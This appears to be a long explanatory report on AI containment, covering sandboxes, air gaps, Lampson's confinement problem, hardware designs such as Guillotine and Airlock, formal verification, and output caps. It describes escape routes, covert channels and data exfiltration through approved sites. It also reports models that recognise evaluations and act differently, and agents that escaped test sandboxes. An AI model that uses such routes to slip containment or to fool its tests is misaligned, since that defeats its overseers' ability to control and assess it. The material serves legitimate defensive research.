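# Containing advanced AI: sandboxes, air gaps and the problem of many independent actors

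## What containment is and the three ways it can end

In AI safety, containment means restricting an AI system so that it affects the world only through channels chosen by its keepers, usually the company that built it. The channels might be a text window that a researcher reads, a folder of files, or a short list of websites. Some writers call this boxing or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three words to mean the same thing.

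The usual containment tool is a sandbox, a software environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach. An air gap is stricter because it physically separates a computer or network from every outside network. Developers can also run a risky model on isolated compute, meaning machines reserved for that model, with few or no links to other systems. Much containment work aims to limit egress, the security term for data leaving a protected system.

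### Models, weights and agents

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Today's leading models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as mathematical structures of interconnected nodes that learn from data. A network learns its rules during training instead of having a person write them out. An algorithm runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strengths of the connections between nodes whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths are called the model's weights.

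According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, a set of numbers that fits on ordinary storage and is cheap to copy. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify.

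An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. Developers build one by adding software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or the use of a computer. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents among the things an agent may do, with little or no human oversight. Containment matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent's bad command runs without a person having to act on it first, as someone must with a chatbot's bad answer.

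Developers run systems they do not yet trust mostly because that is how they find out what they have built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. After the first stage of training, developers typically alternate between further training and tests until the results satisfy them, so every round involves running an unfinished model. They also use some models inside the company, where outsiders have little view of them. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) adds that the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for narrower tasks, and its makers may then be running it without the precautions they would otherwise have taken.

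### Containment, alignment and access control

Containment restricts what an AI system can reach without changing what it tries to do, which is the work of alignment. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails, whatever the cause. The paper applies this idea to the software layer through which an agent acts. It proves mathematically that the layer lets through no forbidden effect, assuming the AI may emit any action the layer can accept. Because the proof does not depend on the model's training or goals, it still holds if the model is badly aligned or more capable.

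The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the layer that Moon and Varshney verified. The proof doesn't cover flaws in the operating system or the hardware. It also doesn't cover whether what the AI writes is true, so a perfectly contained system could still give its operators false advice.

For that reason among others, many researchers treat containment as a support for alignment work. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues accept that it is not a long-term solution and propose it as a tool for testing systems that will eventually have more robust safety properties. These include value learning (the system learns what humans value and furthers it) and corrigibility (the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them). A system with both would not need a container, but they think developers are very unlikely to build one on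 the first try. By contrast, Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* argues that if a system can keep improving itself, people will have to keep both containing and aligning it in perpetuity, and every laboratory and government will have to take part.

Access control covers any rule or mechanism that determines who may use a model or hold a copy of it, from a customer login to the encryption on a weights file. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several such measures separately, including securing weights against theft, giving a limited set of users controlled access, and restricting the open release of high-risk models.

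Containing a model and protecting it from theft are sometimes treated as one task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, lists xAI's protection against theft of its model under "containment". European rules also combine the two. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to guard them against unauthorised access, release and theft, and that the accompanying Code of Practice extends this duty to self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its provider's environment or arranges to keep running elsewhere. A joint duty makes some sense, since hardened servers hinder both thieves and misbehaving models. But a company can do well at one task and badly at the other, so the terms are worth keeping separate.

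### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered the central technical problem of containment long before any AI needed containing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. He imagined a customer running a service that somebody else wrote. If the service calculates taxes, ordinary protection can stop it from reading the customer's other files, but not from sending its owner the income figures the customer had to provide. A wrong calculation leaves evidence in the output, but a leak generally leaves no trace.

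Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as a service writing the data to a file that its owner can open later. Less obviously, the service could encode information in the bill it sends, because its owner must get a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can read a message from the changes in the machine's speed. This signal would be noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding would still get the message through reliably as long as the effect was not zero. He used the term covert channels for paths of this last kind, which nobody intended to carry information at all.

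The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even reading input or sharing a processor involves the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule, under which a confined program may call other programs if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The operating system then has to block every path for leaks. The customer fixes in advance what goes into bills and covert channels. The bill follows a published formula, and the system holds the program's visible workload to a set pattern, slowing the program down if necessary. That can be inefficient, so a customer might prefer to tolerate a small leak and cap its rate.

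Modern designs for AI agents follow the same plan. *Kairos* (2026), a security system for agents, places the model, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts inside one boundary, and lets effects out only through a small, fixed set of channels. Its first assumption is that no other channels exist. Lampson doubted that anyone could establish this rigorously for even a moderately complex system, and his doubt applies here too, as does his point about total isolation. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) observes that a sandbox allowing no interaction would be useless, except as an experiment to see whether the AI could break out.

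AI changes the problem in one respect. Lampson worried about a program leaking secrets to its owner, who was waiting for them. People containing an AI agent also have to worry about what it does, and it may have no accomplice outside.

### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues' 2016 paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that performs about as well as people at most cognitive tasks. In their deliberately silly example of how an AGI might cause trouble, developers train a system to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. As it explores, the system finds bugs, which are as much a part of its world as electricity is of ours. Human players have already used bugs in this game to run their own code. Even without a hostile motive, a capable enough system might move from the game to the computer running it, because it could get a higher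 score there.

They set six requirements for a container for such a system. Among them, it must block unintended channels in or out, including the internet, radio interference, deleted files still on a disk, and anything the system could store from one test to the next. It must protect logs and debugging information, so that a programmer inspecting the system sees its actual computation rather than a version the system chose to show. It must also support reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the system down when it misbehaves, and the system must be unable to remove these checks or study them closely.

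The remaining requirements come from laboratory practice. The same inputs should give the same result, so that researchers can repeat a strange episode with more instruments attached. Researchers should also be able to return the hardware to a pristine state after each test, so the system must never be able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into devices. Experiments that share hardware must have no way to signal to one another, since such a route would be a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

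Several of these requirements exist mainly so that researchers can trust what they observe, rather than to confine the AI. This is why Babcock and colleagues say that an air gap is not enough by itself. An air gap reduces the number of channels but doesn't protect the test data or the test hardware. In 2016 they knew of no available software that met all six requirements. The definition in *AI Sandboxes* (2026) also covers both purposes, since it requires isolation together with monitoring, means of intervention and the capture of evidence.

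How much a containment mechanism hinders work also matters. Babcock and colleagues call a mechanism light if it is about as much trouble as a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work, and heavy if it severely limits the system's usefulness. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers would be heavy. How much hindrance a developer should accept depends on how dangerous the system is. Testing is the main way to learn what a system can do and is inclined to do, but Babcock and colleagues warn that "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves". A system that knows it is being tested will likely want to pass, even when the test is for a property it lacks, and will likely want control of the test environment.

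Developers have to choose the container before they can measure how strong it needs to be, so it should hold even if the system turns out to be significantly more intelligent than anyone expected. This argument depends on a guess about the system's motives, which Babcock and colleagues expected to fit a wide range of AI designs, though not all.

Later evidence makes the guess look reasonable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that some leading models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked very often that it was being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of alignment. Tests can also be unsafe, as AI agents got from test environments onto the open internet in 2026.

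### Out, taken or let out

A release is any event that leaves a capable system running outside controlled conditions. The system can get out by its own actions, or someone can take it, as when an intruder or an employee steals the weights. Someone with the authority to let it out can also do so.

Published classifications divide the cases differently. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates involuntary from voluntary deployment of a technology known to be dangerous. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from public information, groups self-exfiltration and theft together. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala distinguishes escape from voluntary release, for which he finds motives ranging from profit to desperation. He also describes a case in which the system stays in its box but people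 get used to doing whatever it recommends.

Real events may also combine these routes. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher quoted in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, notes that a model might leave its developer's servers because it is misaligned, or because a person inside or outside the company told it to. Theft still deserves its own category because it requires different safeguards. A sandbox restrains a running program but does not protect a stored file from a thief.

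A release is hard to undo, however it happens. Leike's rule of thumb is that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once copies exist elsewhere, finding and securing every one is probably impossible. Even if the weights have reached only a small group, verifying that nobody in it had copied them further would be extremely difficult, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even one person could cause a loss of control by unleashing a capable agent without safeguards.

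Suppose a company keeps its best model in a flawless sandbox, and the model never gets out. An employee who maintains the storage servers could still copy the weights and sell them, because the sandbox restricts only the running model. Even if the staff are all honest, a second company could train an equally capable model a year later and post the weights online. The first company's sandbox would still work, but it would not contain the second model.

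The second company is an actor, which in this report means a person, company, group or state that can decide for itself how to run a capable model. The year it needed is the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its appearance in models that others can obtain. Sotala wrote in 2016 that one careful group's success at containment may be of limited benefit if another group later builds an AI and sets it free on purpose.

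## Sandboxes: isolating a model in software

When a company sandboxes an AI agent, the model usually runs outside the sandbox. It stays on servers with specialised chips, while a separate program takes each command the model writes and runs it inside the sandbox. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes building its testing software this way.

This kind of sandbox limits what the model can do with tools that run inside it. It doesn't limit what the model writes to its user or what it does with tools that run elsewhere, such as the web search that some providers run on their own servers. *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for a testing platform from the nonprofit evaluator METR, advises users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access.

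### From process restrictions to separate hardware

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the computer the untrusted program shares with other software. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on it.

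In the lightest kind of sandbox, the kernel refuses some of a program's requests. Anthropic uses this method in its coding agent, Claude Code. The sandboxed agent can read files, but it can write only within its project folder and can use the network only if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the rules have to cover both files and networks. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private file it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could gain access to the network. The program still shares the kernel with programs outside the sandbox, and it usually runs on the user's own machine.

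A container gives a program its own file system, list of running programs and network settings, so the program appears to be running on a separate computer. But all the containers on a machine send their requests to the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. The tool gVisor reduces this risk by placing a substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the container and the real one. The substitute is slower, and *Sandlock* (2026) notes that it causes problems for some tools for building software.

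A virtual machine has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, and a program that takes over its virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. The virtual machines share the hypervisor, the processor and the memory chips. Virtual machines used to be slow to start, but Firecracker, stripped-down virtualization software that Amazon built for its cloud, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds or less, which is fast enough to give every job a fresh machine.

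The strongest option is to run the untrusted program and its supervisor on separate hardware. They then share only the building, the power supply, the staff and the links that the designers put between them.

This ranking is a rule of thumb. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers are weaker than small virtual machines, but says that how other kernel restrictions compare with virtual machines depends on the attacker. Code quality also matters, and a badly configured virtual machine may protect less than a carefully configured container.

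None of the hardened sandboxes on METR's platform can give a program access to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. If a task needs one, as AI research often does, the user has to grant an exception, and that part of the task runs in an ordinary container on the shared kernel. Babcock and colleagues anticipated this problem in their 2017 guidelines, because the software that drives a GPU is very complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware.

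### The openings one task needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a function that reads dates from spreadsheets, install a package of ready-made code that the function depends on, and run a test. Even this small job needs five openings in the sandbox.

| Step | Channel | What can get out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Receive the task | Commands come in from the program that runs the model, and results go back | Anything in the results, which the model can repeat elsewhere |
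| Write the code | A project folder, often shared with the host computer | Changes to any file in that folder |
| Install the package | A connection to the package's download site | Whatever the agent can put into a request |
| Run the test | Processor time, memory and disk space | A pattern of heavy and light use that other programs may notice |
| Deliver the work | The finished code and a test report | Code that somebody will later run outside the sandbox |

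The people running the sandbox can narrow each of these channels, but closing any of them would stop the task. Running the test opens a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. The delivered code is a channel that is easy to overlook, because the developer wants it to leave the sandbox. Only a review of that code, by a person or another program, protects the machine that runs it next.

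Most of the engineering effort goes into the network connection. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, cloud jobs for its coding agent, Codex, have internet access during setup, when a script installs packages, but not by default once the agent starts work. OpenAI also removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts. This works well if the developer knows in advance what the job requires. If the agent needs another package partway through, the developer must either redo the setup or open the network.

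Developers who give an agent internet access usually permit only a list of approved sites, called an allowlist. OpenAI offers a ready-made list for common packages, which covered 71 domains when the programmer Simon Willison described it in 2025. Users can also limit the agent to certain kinds of web request, such as those that fetch data.

An allowlist permits more than it appears to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company used to think of its list as a filter on destinations. After an outsider showed that data could leave through an approved site, it now thinks of each entry as granting the agent everything that site can do. A site that serves packages may also accept uploads, and a rule that checks only the address can't allow one and block the other.

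Designers can also keep valuable things out of the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's virtual machine holds a meaningless placeholder instead of a password. A program outside the virtual machine swaps in the real password when a request goes to an approved address, and deletes the password from any reply. The agent can then use an account without ever having its password.

### Guillotine, a container for the model itself

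*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a much stricter container that confines the model itself as well as its commands. It is the most complete design of this kind. It assumes that the model may be malicious and may study its container to find a way out, so it tries to leave the model nothing to study.

In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest and the hypervisor take turns running code on the same processor core (one of the units that carry out instructions). Both leave traces in the core's internal memory, and a guest can sometimes use these traces to learn about the hypervisor. Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate cores. The hypervisor's cores have their own memory, and no wiring connects the model's cores to it.

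Control runs only one way, from the hypervisor core to the model core. The hypervisor core can pause the model core, read and change its memory, wipe any leftover traces or cut its power. It also locks the model's memory so that the model can't add new program code to itself while running. Mickens and colleagues intend this as a barrier to self-improvement.

The model can't operate a disk, a network card or even a GPU directly. It reaches each device through what the paper calls a port. The model writes a request into a small area of shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request, operates the device if it is reasonable to do so, and writes the result back. The hypervisor can therefore record everything that enters or leaves. Because the GPUs are also behind ports, it can monitor and alter the model's computation partway through an answer.

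Guillotine also identifies itself to the computers it connects to, with a certificate showing that it runs a potentially dangerous AI. It refuses connections from other Guillotine systems so that contained models can't work together to improve one another.

The design has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model uses its ports under the normal rules.
2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more of them.
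3. **Severed:** every port closes, but the power stays on so that staff can examine the model's memory.
4. **Offline:** the power goes off and switches disconnect the cables, reversibly.
5. **Decapitation:** the system damages its cables, and someone has to replace them before the model can run again.
6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines.

The software can move the system to a stricter level by itself but never to a looser one. Seven administrators share control of the levels, and it takes five votes to loosen restrictions and three to tighten them. A model would therefore have to persuade five administrators to get its restrictions loosened. It would also have to persuade five to prevent a vote to tighten them, since any three of the others could pass one. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if the signals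 stop, the system goes offline.

Guillotine's safeguards don't help if developers run their models on something else, so Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require such a container for models that pose systemic risk, a category in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would visit in person to check the hardware and the destruction mechanisms, and a regulator's computer could remotely verify the platform a model was running on. Companies that complied could receive some protection from liability.

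### What Guillotine leaves unproven

The Guillotine paper describes a design and reports no prototype or measurements. Mickens and colleagues concede that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run, but nobody can say by how much until someone builds it. The increase could be large, because a supervisor would have to handle every request to a GPU.

The biggest gap in Guillotine is the detector, which has to identify when a model is misbehaving. Guillotine can show what the model is doing and act on the detector's findings, but Mickens and colleagues treat the detector itself as a black box. They still count it among the parts that must work for the container to hold. They suggest some candidates, such as filters on the model's output and methods that interrupt dangerous patterns inside the network. If the detector misses a problem and no administrator notices it, the system will stay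 at the standard level however good its kill switches are.

Guillotine also covers only models that have finished training, although agents have escaped sandboxes during training. Its rule against connections between Guillotine systems could cause problems, since companies spread large models over many machines that have to communicate. The paper's discussion of AGI is speculative, as Mickens and colleagues say.

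In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) built a less ambitious system along similar lines. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and uses security features of the processor to protect each from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has only two ways out, one for files and one for network traffic, and both lead to the supervisor. The system is designed to stop even an agent that completely controls its own virtual machine, including the kernel, from changing the rules, reading the passwords or altering the logs.

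The Airlock prototype ran on a small development board. File operations and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, while large transfers ran at half their usual speed or less. Abdollahi and colleagues think the slowdown would barely affect typical agent tasks.

Airlock gives up some of Guillotine's protection. The two virtual machines share a processor, so some covert channels remain. The model may also run elsewhere. Airlock doesn't guarantee protection against an agent that misuses a service it has permission to use.

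### What a proof can guarantee

Guillotine's designers want its software formally verified, which means proving mathematically that the code meets its specification for every possible input. Verification can rule out whole classes of bugs, including many of the memory errors that attackers use to break out of sandboxes, while testing can only check the inputs somebody thought to try.

The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel. Its developers have proved that it behaves as specified, down to the binary code that the processor runs, and that it keeps programs from reading one another's data. *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* gives its size as 8,830 lines of C code. Linux has tens of millions, which is one reason nobody has proved the same things about an ordinary operating system.

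Verified isolation has also reached commercial clouds. In December 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a verified component that keeps virtual machines apart on one of Amazon's newer types of server. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has since made it generally available on those servers. Its engineers kept the component small and designed it from the start to be verified.

Every such proof rests on assumptions. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the boot code is correct. Their model of the hardware is also incomplete, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges. The proof that secrets don't leak covers data stored in the kernel but not timing, so covert timing channels may remain. The developers have built defences against these channels, but verification was still under way when *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for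 Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addressed one part of it.

Some tools provide less than a full proof. In *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, Blain (2026) presents his own firm's tool for finding one family of arithmetic errors in the code around a sandbox. The tool checks simplified extracts instead of whole programs, so a clean result is weak evidence about the rest of the code.

A proof also can't show that the specification is a good one. When data left Anthropic's product through an approved site, the sandbox was enforcing its rules correctly, and a verified sandbox would also have let the data out. Anthropic found that the standard parts of its containers, such as hypervisors, held up, but the parts it had written itself had flaws. This suggests verifying or simplifying the custom code around a kernel as well as the kernel itself. *AI Sandboxes* says that a safety claim is only as strong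 as the weakest evidence it needs.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

Stronger containers are usually more expensive or more trouble to use. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues give examples of light, medium and heavy containment. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and ordinary software sandboxes. Medium containment includes specialised hardware, live supervision that staff test with drills, and stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Working under medium containment costs the same order of magnitude as working without it.

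Heavy containment is for a system that might find any weakness that exists. Researchers might allow it only a few yes-or-no answers and shuffle even those, so that it can't use them to pass a message. They might also run it entirely on encrypted data, which is extremely slow.

Babcock and colleagues largely agree with the objection that developers in a race will choose light containment measures. They write that heavy measures would make anyone who used them fall behind, and that researchers who don't expect a breakthrough will tolerate very little inconvenience.

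Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. He recruited largely through his own contacts and calls the result anecdotal. Companies also feel pressure to loosen isolation. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. It later moved the part that directs the agent outside, because the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic judged the loss of security minimal, since the agent's code still runs inside.

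Babcock and colleagues reply that containment is still worth having if it takes little effort. Systems well short of superintelligence might escape too, and simple measures could stop some of them. They are especially useful to a group that has made a breakthrough without noticing, because it would never have put in the effort for stronger containment.

Light containment can save work, which gives developers in a hurry a good reason to adopt it. Claude Code originally asked its user's permission for each risky action, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. After Anthropic added a sandbox, requests fell by 84% because the agent could do more without supervision.

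Babcock and colleagues recommend defence in depth, which means combining several barriers so that a flaw in one doesn't open the whole container. For example, a process sandbox might sit inside a virtual machine on a computer with no internet connection. If something breaks through an inner layer, alarms in the outer layers can alert staff, who can shut the system down before it gets further.

How much layering helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers has a one-in-ten chance of failing against a particular system. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. If whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, the chance is still one in ten. Babcock and colleagues want layers of different kinds because two similar sandboxes may well share a weakness.

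One layer of protection can also interfere with another. The virtual machine around Claude Cowork kept out the security software that customers use to monitor their computers, so the agent was better confined but harder to watch. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. Developers may also switch off an alarm that keeps going off for no reason.

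Layers of containment are less likely to fail independently when the system inside is more capable, because skill at finding flaws is useful against every layer. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched public records of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy for humans to find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to hold against something smarter than a human.

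## Air gaps and isolated compute

A sandbox uses software to block connections that physically exist. An air gap removes those connections, so even a program that controls all the software on its machine has no cable or radio to send anything through. An air gap is therefore the obvious next step for anyone who expects a capable system to find flaws in its sandbox. But it makes ordinary work much slower, and few developers use air gaps for AI.

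### What counts as an air gap

A standard internet security glossary says two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and data moves between them only manually. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to the first condition. The addition would exclude systems connected by Wi-Fi rather than by cable.

People often use "air gap" more loosely. Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025) warns that it can now mean a network with an indirect connection to the internet. Waterfall sells equipment for linking protected networks, so it has an interest in the distinction, but the warning is fair because several weaker arrangements are also called air gaps.

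NIST, the US standards institute, defines a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks with different levels of protection. The networks remain physically connected, so a mistake in the rules or a flaw in the firewall itself can let unwanted traffic through. A private network keeps outsiders from joining, but its computers can often reach the internet through a shared gateway.

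A one-way link, or data diode, comes closer to an air gap. NIST's *Data Diode* entry describes a device that lets data travel in only one direction. According to NIST, the hardware in the best versions physically cannot send anything back. A power station might use a diode to send readings out while letting nothing in, whereas a developer containing an AI would want data to go in and nothing to come out. But a model is no use if nobody can see its answers, so the developer needs a second path to get them out. Using a second diode for this creates a two-way connection again, though one that is easier to inspect.

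Cloud companies also sell "isolated" regions, which are groups of data centres reserved for government secrets. These regions have no open link to the public internet, but customers reach them over classified networks that join many sites. Shakudo, which sells AI infrastructure, lists a classified cloud separately from a fully air-gapped site, where data moves only on controlled media.

Even careful designs mix these arrangements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for AI companies that want to reach the highest security level RAND proposed for model weights, which means withstanding the most capable state attackers. All development, training and internal use would take place on a network with no outside connections, and "weight enclaves" inside that network would hold the most sensitive models. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too,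 but they keep a narrow connection to the surrounding network for requests and answers, so only the outer boundary is an air gap by the glossary's definition.

### What still has to cross

People working with an air-gapped model have to bring in software updates and training data, take out results, and go in and out themselves. Each crossing can weaken the isolation.

Both installing and skipping updates can endanger an air-gapped system. Staff have to download and install each update by hand, TechTarget notes, and if they become lax, the software falls out of date and keeps flaws that attackers already know about. But every update also brings in something from outside. The best-known example of this danger is Stuxnet, malicious software that reached a disconnected site on removable media, as ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping* recounts.

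Training data is harder to check than software because there is so much of it. An attacker could plant material that corrupts the model or sabotages research. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to hold all outside data in a separate area until it has passed automated screening and human review. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Nobody can read the trillions of words that go into a leading model, so human reviewers would mostly see samples and whatever the software flagged.

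Results taken off an isolated computer can carry hidden information out. Lampson's tax program could hide information in a bill, and an AI could do the same in a chart or a piece of code. As with a sandbox, the AI's work also crosses the gap when researchers later run its code on a connected computer.

Staff can make mistakes, take bribes or carry out data on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which can hold a terabyte. A capable system might also try to persuade them to help it. The SL5 draft therefore bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from secure areas. It allows people in without an escort only in pairs, and only after they have passed the deepest of five levels of vetting. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

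Computers also give off radio waves, heat and sound that can carry information, so secure sites shield their equipment or keep a safe distance around it.

### Advanced models on classified networks

Governments already run leading models on networks kept apart from the public internet. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon uses commercial frontier models on classified systems. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work that used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers after a contract dispute. Users of Maven, a military system run by the software company Palantir, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok.

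A classified network may connect many sites and users, so it is not necessarily air-gapped in the strict sense. Other military AI is even less isolated. The Pentagon's general-purpose platform, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.7 million users. Its versions of ChatGPT and Grok are approved for sensitive but unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

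Some agencies run models on local machines. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure* describes this practice on classified networks and in places where connections are unreliable or deliberately denied. The article reads like a supplier promoting its own products, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

In all these cases, the isolation mainly protects the government's data from outsiders. It has drawbacks as a way to contain an AI. The network holds many sensitive files and systems that the model may be able to reach. Running the model there also requires putting a copy of its weights on the network or on a machine that serves the network. The developer then has one more copy to worry about and can usually see less of how people use the model.

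RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that would run finished AI models and protect them. Each would split its system into strictly separated parts, connect networks through one-way links and use mathematically verified rules to control what crosses between them. RAND thinks companies could build these centers now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them impractical for most other uses.

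### Why developers rarely disconnect

Fixed software is tolerable for a model that answers questions, but much less so for one that researchers are still building, because they change the code constantly and much of it depends on packages that other people publish online. In the SL5 design, all code has to pass tests and be digitally signed before it can run in an enclave. This requirement is even harder to work with when the model is an agent learning to program, because installing packages is part of what it is learning.

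AI software makes outside connections that its users may have forgotten. It may download a model, send logs to a monitoring service or send an answer to another company's model for grading. A team that wants to work offline has to find all of these connections and replace the services they reach. It can find them by disconnecting the system from the internet in a test and seeing what breaks.

The size of training clusters is another obstacle. They often belong to a cloud company whose staff manage them remotely, and developers may spread a training run over several sites. Under the SL5 draft, enclaves at different sites could not connect directly, and any transfer too big for the outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Chips training one model typically exchange updates every few seconds, which is too often to carry them on disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that training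 across sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule. As a speculative alternative, they suggest methods that exchange updates once a day.

Isolation would also restrict remote work. Staff in another city could join the isolated network over an encrypted link, but their office would need the same physical protection as the data centre, so nobody could work from home.

A company also can't do all this at the last minute, because secure buildings and chips with the right security features take years to plan. The SL5 group, whose contributors include security staff from leading AI companies, is trying to make it possible for developers to reach this level within six months of choosing to, by 2028 or 2029. To do so, developers would have to pay for part of the isolation well before anyone knows whether it will be necessary.

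Nobody has published a good estimate of how much an air gap would slow a leading developer's research. One anonymous US official told Vincent that, with a commercial model at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil was less isolated than an air-gapped system, but it didn't let users build agents or connect the model to their email. This is one person's impression, and it is more about restricted tools than air gaps, but a company in a race would notice even a much smaller slowdown.

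Official advice does not treat disconnection as the norm. A NIST draft recommends encryption, access management and monitoring for AI data centres, and "sometimes physical air-gapping", according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. These measures are meant to keep training data clean and lawful, not to contain a model.

### The case for testing offline

The argument for air gaps became more pressing in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment's only outside connection was a limited one for installing software. In IT Brew's article *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that such a test should be run "completely air-gapped away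 from the internet".

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar suggestion to CNN's Gold in *What went wrong*. She said companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there, instead of testing in the cloud. She also wanted a way to cut off a model's network access by hand during risky tests.

Testing suits an air gap better than training does. A finished model with a trillion weights can run on a few specialised servers in one room. For a hacking test, engineers can load the software packages in advance and set up practice targets on the same isolated network, so the model can attack them without being able to reach a real company.

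Offline testing would still be inconvenient. Each round of testing during training would require carrying a new copy of the weights to the test site and protecting it on the way. Some tasks also need the live internet, and a model might behave differently on a network that is obviously fake. So it makes sense to reserve offline tests for the most dangerous abilities. Ji's manual switch would take less work, but it helps only if somebody notices the problem before the model has done any damage.

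### Capping what goes out

A developer that can't disconnect its computers can still limit how much data leaves them. This works best for very large secrets, such as model weights. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many home connections reach, copying it out takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the developer caps all outgoing data at one gigabyte per day, it takes 1,000 days.

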